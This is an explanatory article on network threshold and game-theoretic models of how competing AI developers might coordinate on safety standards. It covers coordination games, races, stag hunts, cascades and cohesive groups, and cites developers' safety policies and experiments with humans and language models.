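# Coordination on safety standards among competing AI developers: network models of threshold adoption

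## What does it mean for AI developers to coordinate on a safety standard?

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules on testing, safeguards, release or pausing that a developer can adopt and that others can observe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each published their own. How much a company benefits from following such rules depends partly on how many others follow similar ones. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but it loses far fewer if the rival also spends the month. Technologies and conventions spread through choices with the same structure, and economists and computer scientists have built models that predict which option a group settles on and what might move it to a different one.

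In these models, developers coordinate on a standard whenever they end up using the same one. They may do this by agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). But explicit agreement has legal risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (2026) mentions a lawsuit that accuses four developers of breaching antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Developers can also reach a common standard without any agreement, as each adjusts to what the others do, and the models mostly describe this process.

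### What a standard can require

Some standards fix a level of capability in advance and attach safeguards to it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI still uses a similar scheme. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which triggers stronger safeguards. This level means that the model, if suitably equipped, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

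The alternative is to judge case by case. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still names capability thresholds, but at each one it recommends a strong argument that the risk is under control instead of a fixed list of protections. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then suffice. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. This makes coordination harder, because rivals can more easily see whether a company paused at a published level than whether its argument was good. But fixed levels can also be hard to check, which reduces their advantage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often measure their own levels with internal, proprietary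 tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

Standards also differ in who does the checking. Under Anthropic's policy, its own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Outside review is required when the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. A stricter standard would require outside testing before every release. Developers have taken some steps in that direction. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company now gives staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees, and METR will publish its results. Six companies also signed the White House Accord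 on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which calls for an external auditor or evaluator at each company. But the Accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026) notes that it does not name the auditors or specify what they must test.

Real standards have many parts, and the published thresholds differ widely between companies. The models reduce this to a choice between two standards. Here, the strict standard requires outside testing before release, and the weak standard accepts a developer's own report.

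### Why one developer's choice matters to another

Outside testing is cheaper when several developers ask for the same tests. An evaluator has to build the tests and hire specialists to interpret them, and can reuse much of that work only for clients who want the same tests. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared measurement procedure, so that auditors could compare companies' thresholds. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might provide some of what this requires. According to Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese summary of press reports for Wallstreetcn, its intended functions include supporting third-party testing before release, setting common rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. A developer with its own standard would presumably benefit less from such a body than one that uses the common standard.

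Staff and customers compare developers too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the mechanism but objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have reason to cite the practice whether or not it affected their decision. Amodei is also not a neutral source. Insurers that cover AI companies would also have reasons to compare standards, although this is inferred from what insurers do in other industries.

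Regulators can turn common practice into law. Anterola and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require the kind of safety framework that companies had promised voluntarily. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier developers to publish frameworks and undergo independent evaluation. The law firm Piper Alderman cautions in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that no draft legislation exists yet and that the government has not said which companies or models the rules would cover. If lawmakers copy what most developers already do, a developer with an unusual standard may have to rework it.

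A developer can also lose out by being the only one to slow down. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal commentary on the rewrite, notes that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. Anthropic now makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

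Anterola and colleagues quote a similar-sounding statement from Google DeepMind, that its framework effectively reduces the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. That statement is about a standard's benefit to society, whereas the models are based on its value to the company that adopts it. A developer could fully accept Google DeepMind's point and still find the weak standard more profitable.

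Companies also learn from one another, which is a different kind of influence. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, illustrate it with a study of Iowa farmers, most of whom first heard of hybrid seed corn from salesmen but were convinced to try it by their neighbours' experience. The farmers gained information from their neighbours but did not need to plant the same corn. A developer that reads a rival's safety policy may likewise learn that a precaution is workable, and Anthropic (2026) has said that it hoped its policy would serve as an example for others. Easley and Kleinberg's network model and the six-developer example below both leave out information and include only the direct benefit of making the same choice as one's neighbours.

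### Games, neighbours and thresholds

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which the result for each party depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A party's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for it. Its best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. In an equilibrium, every party is playing a best reply, so none can gain by changing its choice alone.

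In a coordination game, each party does better by choosing what the others choose, and more than one equilibrium can exist. For example, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), note that a manufacturer gains little by departing from the USB standard, because its product would then fit few devices. Safety standards may not work this way, since a developer can sometimes profit by cutting corners while its rivals are careful, which makes the problem a race rather than a coordination game.

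A network model also specifies which developers affect each other, by linking them. Two linked developers are neighbours. Each developer picks one standard to use with all its neighbours, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each link. Its threshold is the share of its neighbours that must use a standard before it prefers that standard too. Easley and Kleinberg focus on neighbours because people often care more about what their friends and colleagues do than about what the whole population does.

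For AI developers, a link could stand for any of the connections described above. Two developers might use the same evaluator, sell to the same customers, hire from the same pool of researchers, answer to the same regulator, or watch each other's release dates. The network depends on which connection is chosen. For example, a Chinese and an American company may compete for customers but have no regulator in common, so they would be linked under one definition and not the other. Nobody appears to have measured any of these links between AI developers, so every network drawn for them is an assumption. All the leading developers may even be linked to one another, in which case each one's decision would depend on the share of all the other developers that have adopted the standard.

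The simplest models also treat every link as mutual and equally strong, which is doubtful when a small company watches a large one more closely than the reverse. *Diffusion, Influence and Best-Response Dynamics in Networks* (2017) lists variants with one-way and weighted links, and *Network Threshold Games* (2024) allows each party its own threshold.

### Six developers and two standards

For example, a network of six developers, A to F, might have seven links. A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and C is also linked to D.

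If two linked developers both use the strict standard, each receives 3 from that link. If both use the weak standard, each receives 2. If their standards differ, each receives 0. These numbers are illustrative, and Easley and Kleinberg use the same payoffs in a worked example.

To find the threshold, we let s be the payoff from a link where both developers use the strict standard, and w the payoff from a link where both use the weak one. We consider a developer with d neighbours, k of which use the strict standard.

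- The strict standard pays it s × k.
- The weak standard pays it w × (d − k).

The strict standard is at least as good when

s × k ≥ w × (d − k).

Adding w × k to both sides gives (s + w) × k ≥ w × d, and dividing by d and by (s + w) gives

k/d ≥ w/(s + w).

The left side is the share of neighbours that use the strict standard, and the right side is the threshold. With s = 3 and w = 2, the threshold is 2/5. Raising s to 4 while keeping w at 2 would lower it to 1/3, and equal payoffs would give 1/2. Only the ratio of the two payoffs matters, so payoffs of 30 and 20 would give the same threshold as 3 and 2.

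Since neighbours come in whole numbers, the threshold of 0.4 translates into the following requirements.

| Developer | Neighbours | Strict neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 of 2 |
| B | A, C | 1 of 2 |
| C | A, B, D | 2 of 3 |
| D | C, E, F | 2 of 3 |
| E | D, F | 1 of 2 |
| F | D, E | 1 of 2 |

If only A uses the strict standard, C would earn 3 by matching A and 4 by matching B and D, so it keeps the weak standard. If A and B both use the strict standard, C would earn 6 by matching them and 2 by matching D, so it switches. This rule is myopic, meaning that C considers only what its neighbours do now and not how they might react.

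Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, describe the game with a single number θ, the difficulty of a joint task. In their version, a party gains by taking part when the share of its neighbours taking part exceeds θ. The example fits this form because the advantage of the strict standard over the weak one is 3k − 2(d − k) = 5(k − 0.4d), so θ is 0.4. In their game, a pair has two equilibria only when θ is between 0 and 1. The fraction w/(s + w) is always in that range when both payoffs are positive, so the formula assumes a coordination problem and cannot describe a developer that prefers the weak standard whatever its neighbours do.

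### Two stable outcomes

Suppose all six developers use the strict standard. A earns 6 from its two links and C earns 9 from its three. A developer that switched alone would match none of its neighbours and earn 0, so nobody switches, and "all strict" is an equilibrium. Now suppose all six use the weak standard. A earns 4 and C earns 6. A developer that switched alone would still earn 0, so "all weak" is also an equilibrium.

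Every developer earns more when all are strict (42 in total) than when all are weak (28 in total). But when all are weak, no developer can gain by switching alone. Easley and Kleinberg call the two uniform outcomes the obvious equilibria of such a game, and note that mixtures of the two behaviours can also be stable. Which equilibrium the group reaches depends not only on the payoffs but also on where the developers start and who moves first.

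The payoffs of 3 and 2 measure what a matched link is worth to the developers, not how much harm a standard prevents, so "strict" and "weak" are only labels in the model. If the weak standard were worth 3 and the strict one 2, the weak standard would have the threshold of 0.4 and the strict one 0.6, and every result about how the strict standard spreads would apply to the weak one instead. This could easily be the realistic case. The strict standard may be worth more if an evaluator's approval wins customers, but the weak one is worth more if an earlier release wins more of them.

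## When is adopting a standard a coordination problem, and when is it a race?

Threshold models assume that a standard becomes more attractive to a developer as more of its neighbours adopt it. The six-developer example builds this in by giving two linked developers a payoff of zero when their standards differ. But a developer with a weak standard may get a positive payoff from a link to one with a strict standard, and the size of that payoff largely determines whether a strict standard can spread.

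Let c be the payoff to a weak developer from a link with a strict one, and leave the other payoffs as they were. A developer with d neighbours, k of them strict, then earns 3k from the strict standard and ck + 2(d − k) from the weak one. The strict standard is at least as good when

k/d ≥ 2/(5 − c).

With c = 0 the threshold is 0.4, as before. It rises to 2/3 when c is 2 and to 1 when c is 3. If c is above 3, no share of strict neighbours is enough.

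### Three payoff tables

Each table below shows what one developer earns from one link. With c = 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Own standard | Neighbour strict | Neighbour weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 2 |

Here a developer gains from being safe only if its neighbour is also safe. "All strict" and "all weak" are both still equilibria, but a cascade needs more initial adopters. With the original payoffs, A and B could keep the strict standard on their own, but now each needs both its neighbours to be strict. If only A and B are strict, A earns 3 and could earn 4 by returning to the weak standard. If C joins them, A and B earn 6 each and have no reason to leave, while C earns 6 under either standard and so only just stays. D would earn 3 by joining and 6 by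 staying weak, so the standard spreads no further.

With c = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cutting corners always pays.

| Own standard | Neighbour strict | Neighbour weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 |

A developer earns more with the weak standard whatever its neighbour does, although both would prefer being strict together (3 each) to being weak together (2 each). Being strict loses A 4 if both its neighbours are weak (0 instead of 4) and 2 if both are strict (6 instead of 8). Adoption by others therefore reduces the loss from being strict but never removes it, so no cascade can start, even if one developer stays strict on principle.

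Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, and that it gets worse as more parties take part, because each party benefits less from its own restraint while the temptation to defect stays the same. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the parties are patient, don't expect their dealings to end at a fixed point, and can observe one another's actions. Dasdan thinks AI development doesn't meet these conditions. However, the paper is preliminary, and its main evidence on AI comes from the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, which differs a lot from companies competing for customers.

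Two payoffs change in the free-rider case. A weak developer again earns 4 beside a strict one, and a strict developer now earns 3 whatever its neighbour does.

| Own standard | Neighbour strict | Neighbour weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 3 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 |

This might describe a company that finds and publishes a fix for a flaw that all models share. Its rivals become safer without doing the work themselves, and would gain little by repeating it. When all developers in the group are weak, A earns 4 but would earn 6 by becoming strict. When all are strict, A earns 6 but would earn 8 by becoming weak. A developer benefits from the strict standard only while at most half of its neighbours use it, so the threshold is an upper limit. The first developers adopt readily, but each adoption gives neighbours a reason to hold back, and the group ends up mixed. A few early adopters are therefore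 poor evidence that a cascade has begun.

### One race, several tables

The same competition can move from one table to another when a single number changes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use a game that shows this well. Two players act as companies and choose in every round between Safe and Unsafe development, without seeing the other's choice first. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount:

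- If both play Safe, each earns 1.
- If both play Unsafe, each earns 2.
- If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players share it equally.

Choosing Unsafe also raises a player's private risk of a setback. This risk equals a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60% and a player chose Unsafe in half the rounds, the risk is 30%. Only a winner or a tied player faces this risk, and a player that suffers a setback loses everything it earned in the race.

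Unsafe is the better choice in any single round, since 2.4 is more than 1 and 2 is more than 0.6. But the total payoff over the whole race also depends on the prize and the setback. The expected totals for two simple strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, are as follows, where r is the maximum risk.

| Own strategy | Rival Always Safe | Rival Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
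| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

Two Safe players tie, so each gets half the prize of 100 plus nine payments of 1, for a total of 59. A Safe player facing an Unsafe one loses the prize and gets only nine payments of 0.6, for a total of 5.4. The Unsafe player gets the whole prize plus nine payments of 2.4, for a total of 121.6, if no setback occurs.

Mutual Safe play is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − r), so when r is at least about 0.515. Mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium when 68 × (1 − r) is at least 5.4, so when r is at most about 0.921. Both are equilibria when r is between these two values. Below that range only mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium, and above it only mutual Safe play is.

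The game also changes at a maximum risk of about 0.132. Below that, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma and both do better by racing. From there up to 0.515, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 0.3, for example, an Unsafe player earns 85.1 against a Safe rival and 47.6 against an Unsafe one, in both cases more than a Safe player would earn. At r = 0.6, those payoffs fall to 48.6 and 27.2, and the game is a stag hunt.

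Within the stag-hunt range, Safe play requires less trust as the risk rises. At r = 0.6, a player should choose Always Safe only if it thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At r = 0.9, 3% is enough. The free-rider table does not appear at any level of risk, because each player's setback is private and a rival's caution does not reduce it.

This picture assumes that players cannot react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider players who start either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. With these strategies available, Always Safe is never an equilibrium at the three levels of risk they study. A copier that starts Unsafe gains half a step on an Always Safe rival in the first round, plays Safe from then on, and wins with hardly any risk. At a maximum risk of 0.6, the only remaining equilibria involve Unsafe play. At 0.9, the copier that starts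 Safe becomes the only equilibrium strategy, partly because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival for the rest of the race, and the model assumes that losers face no setback. In a real market, a company that falls behind can still be harmed by its own unsafe products.

### How people and language models played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They paired the participants at random, offered a prize worth £2, and set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. After each round, the players saw both sides' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

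From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but this did not happen. The result counts against the theory, because the rival's likely behaviour should matter a great deal at 60% and hardly at all at 90%. Participants' attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their play either.

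The higher rate at 10% is hard to interpret. The researchers added that condition later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The difference was no longer statistically significant with controls for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds that a participant played Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if a rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. A threshold model depends on this kind of conditional behaviour, although here it spreads the unsafe choice. The link was weaker and just missed significance (p = 0.057) in the planned statistical model, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from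 pairs in which both players happened to prefer Unsafe.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker still. The effect appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, but it is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controls for the player's first move and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. After rounds in which the player alone chose Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers present these patterns as associations, not causes.

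In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans. Some models reacted strongly to the risk. Gemini-3-Flash played Unsafe in every round at a maximum risk of 10% and about 54% of the time at 90%, whereas GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout. Models with averages close to the human one did not necessarily play like humans. Pham and colleagues also sorted the races into eleven typical patterns. Humans appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

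These differences probably reflect the models and their prompts more than competition. Changing the prompt's description of how willing the company's executive was to take risks moved the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models they compared, and they call their findings exploratory.

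Neither experiment shows which payoff table AI companies face. The human players were strangers with very little at stake, and the designers chose the payoffs. The human study suggests that people may respond more to a rival's last move than to a calculation of expected earnings.

### When a disaster would hit every company

In the race game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. This assumption is wrong for the most serious dangers of AI, and two models from 2026 instead assume that a disaster ends every company's profits.

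In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. No disaster can occur while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can occur at any moment, and its chance per unit of time (the hazard) stays the same or grows as capability moves further ahead. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

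The firms can pace, which means that both advance at speed g and stay exactly at the safe level, or they can race. In the simplest version, the hazard has a constant value λ whenever capability is above the safe level, and the firms discount future profits at rate r. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, the value of each option per unit of current profit is

- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
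- racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together. But this is not enough to rule out a race. A firm whose rival races anyway compares the hazard with the growth it would give up by slowing down alone, and that is larger, at (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
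- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and r = 3, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.34. Both firms would rather pace, but as in a stag hunt, neither would slow down if it expected its rival to race. If safety knowledge advanced faster, at g = 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard would rule out constant racing.

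In the low-hazard region, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace. The region is easy to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't one, because neither firm would sign an agreement to slow down even if someone could enforce it. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Other people could lose far more, which would give them reason to want a slower pace even though neither firm does.

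In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing with a threat. Each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and races forever once the other departs from it. The threat works only if the rival learns of a departure soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys the model, which is when the rival first learns of it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before the rival responds. If the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, firms cannot sustain joint pacing once the delay exceeds some maximum. Pacing can also fail because it starts too late. When capability is already far beyond the safe level, firms prefer to race because they would lose too much growth and face danger for too long while waiting for safety to catch up.

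Unequal companies may make different choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The outcome depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If it is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is less bad and the states are nearly level, both race, and some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. In other cases, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. But when one state has a clear lead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races because it sees no other chance of winning.

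That last outcome looks like the free-rider table, with one careful party and one careless one, but the cause is different. The state that is behind gains a chance of overtaking rather than the protection a free rider gets. If the same holds for companies, the leader could adopt a strict standard without setting off a cascade of adoption among those behind it. Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, which nobody can observe. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper shows that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but it is much weaker evidence on whether one currently is.

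### Why audits might not slow a race

A company can accept strict testing and still develop as fast as it can. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power goes to research on more capable models. More research brings a very advanced system sooner and improves the laboratory's chance of a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of every laboratory. With three laboratories and Gan's illustrative numbers, the last stretch of development takes 18 months in a race, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research shares, it takes 69 months, and the probability is about 4%.

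Gan finds two reasons for the difference. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm that its speed may cause, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. To compare these reasons, Gan calculates how much another month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard for a laboratory to accept it. At the assumed discount rate of 0.25% a month, a laboratory that counted all the harm would require a 0.25% reduction. Each of three laboratories counts only a third of the harm, so it would require 0.75%. At the assumed racing speed, a month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3%, so laboratories with no other motive would slow down. Gan attributes the gap between 0.75% and 8.3% to the contest for the prize.

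The White House Accord sets no limit on speed. In the paper's model, audits can reduce the danger by making laboratories put more effort into safety, but the race continues at the same pace because each laboratory still chooses its research share and gains as much as before from arriving earlier. Even if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

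A speed limit that binds only one laboratory does not help much. Its rivals slow down somewhat in response, as a threshold model requires, but not enough to bring the group to a common pace.

The argument about the Accord depends less on the exact numbers than the 69-month estimate does. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. The strength of the contest is then inferred as whatever value makes that choice rational, rather than measured. Laboratories that privately thought the danger small would also race, even for a much smaller prize, and a common rule would appeal to them less.

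### What places a standard in one table or another

A real standard combines several requirements, which may belong to different tables. Common test procedures and reporting formats are probably a coordination problem, because a company wins few customers by insisting on its own, so c is low.

A compulsory wait before release is more likely to start a race. If a company that skips the wait can win customers and keep them, c may well exceed 3, and adopting the wait becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the customers would return once the careful company releases its model, or if they refuse to buy untested models, c is lower and the choice is closer to a stag hunt. The number of customers a company can gain by skipping the wait, and how long they stay, therefore matter as much as the cost of the tests.

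Developers' incentives also depend on who bears the harm when something goes wrong. In the race game, raising the maximum private risk from 30% to 60% is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Liability law could have a similar effect if careless developers expect to pay damages. When the harm falls on everyone, each developer considers only its own share. If one developer's precautions also protect its rivals, as published safety research does, the rivals have a reason to leave the work to that developer.

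Finally, a standard that depends on mutual restraint needs rules that let developers see one another's conduct in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden models suggests that disclosure of internal systems would support such a standard better than disclosure at release, when a rival may already have its lead.

The strict standard in the six-developer example includes both a shared system of tests and a delay before release. The example sets c at 0, which suits the tests much better than the delay. That value fits the whole standard only where customers, insurers or regulators reject a model that no outsider has tested.

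## How does one adoption set off others, and what stops the chain?

In a coordination problem, one developer's adoption of the strict standard can start a cascade, or the chain can stop after one or two adoptions. A very small difference between two groups may decide which happens.

### A crowd of one hundred people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot may break out. Everyone can see everyone else, and each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 take part.

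Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

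The average willingness of a group therefore doesn't predict how many of its members will act. If no AI developer adopts a standard, most may still be ready to follow a modest number of others, and the group may lack only a company willing to move second. Widespread adoption is also poor evidence that most developers were keen from the start. A survey of how much companies favour outside testing wouldn't predict adoption, because adoption depends on how many others each company is waiting for, and especially on the companies waiting for very few.

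Chance also affects how far a chain goes. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 that form at random in a large city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0%, so that nobody riots. It has a further 14% chance of containing one person with a threshold of 0% and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so that only one person riots. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city. The group of companies that build the most capable AI models is much smaller than 100, so whether it includes one company with a low threshold could easily decide the outcome.

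### The tipping diagram

The process can be written as a short equation. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. If 60% have joined, the people who take part at the next step are those with thresholds of up to 60%, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The group reaches an equilibrium when F(r) = r. On a graph of F against the threshold, this is where the curve meets the diagonal.

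The economist Thomas Schelling worked with a similar diagram around the same time, and Granovetter says he adapted the idea of thresholds from Schelling's earlier models of residential segregation. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling assumed a smooth curve, and his main finding was that it may have several equilibria. His examples included attendance at seminars, jaywalking and daylight saving time.

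For example, suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The curve then meets the diagonal at about 1%, 14% and 100%. If 13% of the group has joined, some members find too few others taking part and withdraw, and the share falls to 12%, 9%, 5% and finally about 1%. If 16% has joined, the share rises to 18%, 25%, 52% and then almost everyone. The crossing at 14% is the tipping point, and a group that starts close to it moves away in one direction or the other.

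Granovetter kept the mean threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. In a crowd of 100 where no one is rioting at first, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation approaches 12.2. Just above that value, the two lower crossings disappear and nearly all 100 people riot. As the standard deviation increases further, the number falls towards 50. A group can thus become much more likely to act when its members' thresholds vary more, because more people have very low thresholds.

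In all these examples, people respond to the whole crowd. Granovetter also lets them give more weight to friends. Suppose 48 of 100 people have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% has not. If 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and each friend counts twice, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations with such friendships, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually no longer rioted in full. For most of the settings tested, the most common result was a single rioter. The pattern of friendships can therefore affect the outcome as much as the thresholds do.

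### One committed developer among six

In the six-developer example, the link CD joins the triangles ABC and DEF, and the threshold for the strict standard is 0.4. Suppose A keeps the strict standard whatever the others do, while the other five start with the weak one and respond to the others' current choices without looking ahead.

| Developer | Strict neighbours | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
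| B | A | 1/2 | switches |
| C | A and B | 2/3 | switches |
| D | C | 1/3 | stays weak |
| E | none | 0 | stays weak |
| F | none | 0 | stays weak |

C doesn't switch until B does, because A alone is only 1/3 of C's neighbours. After C switches, D would earn 3 by matching C but 4 by matching E and F, so it stays with the weak standard. E and F therefore never have a strict neighbour. The cascade ends with three strict developers, although all six would earn more if everyone were strict.

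Small improvements in the strict standard may not change this result. If a strict link were worth 3.9 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 0.34, and D would still keep the weak standard. At 4, the threshold is 1/3, which is just low enough for D to switch, and E and F then follow. *Network Threshold Games* describes the general pattern. When people can choose between only two actions, the effect of a change either stops completely or continues at full strength instead of fading with distance.

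### Why cohesive groups stop a cascade

D, E and F form a cohesive group, as Morris defines it in *Contagion* (2000). A group is p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. E and F have all their neighbours in the group and D has two of its three, so the group is 2/3-cohesive.

If the strict standard has threshold q, a group of developers on the weak standard can keep it out when every member has more than a fraction 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. In the example, 1 − q is 0.6, and 2/3 is more than that. As long as the initial adopters keep the strict standard, it reaches everyone else if and only if the rest of the network contains no such group.

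A cohesive group is enough to stop the standard because no member has a reason to switch first. While all the other members are still weak, more than a fraction 1 − q of any member's neighbours are weak, so the strict share is below the threshold q.

Only a cohesive group can stop the standard from spreading. If a cascade ends before reaching everyone, less than a share q of each remaining weak developer's neighbours must be strict, or that developer would have switched. More than 1 − q of its neighbours are therefore weak, so the remaining developers form a cohesive group.

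Morris proves the corresponding theorem for an infinite population in which each player has a limited number of neighbours and all links are mutual. In this setting, a network's contagion threshold is the highest threshold at which a behaviour can spread from some finite group to everyone. Morris shows that it equals the smallest p for which removing any finite set of players still leaves an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group. Morris assumes an infinite population for convenience and expects similar results for large finite ones.

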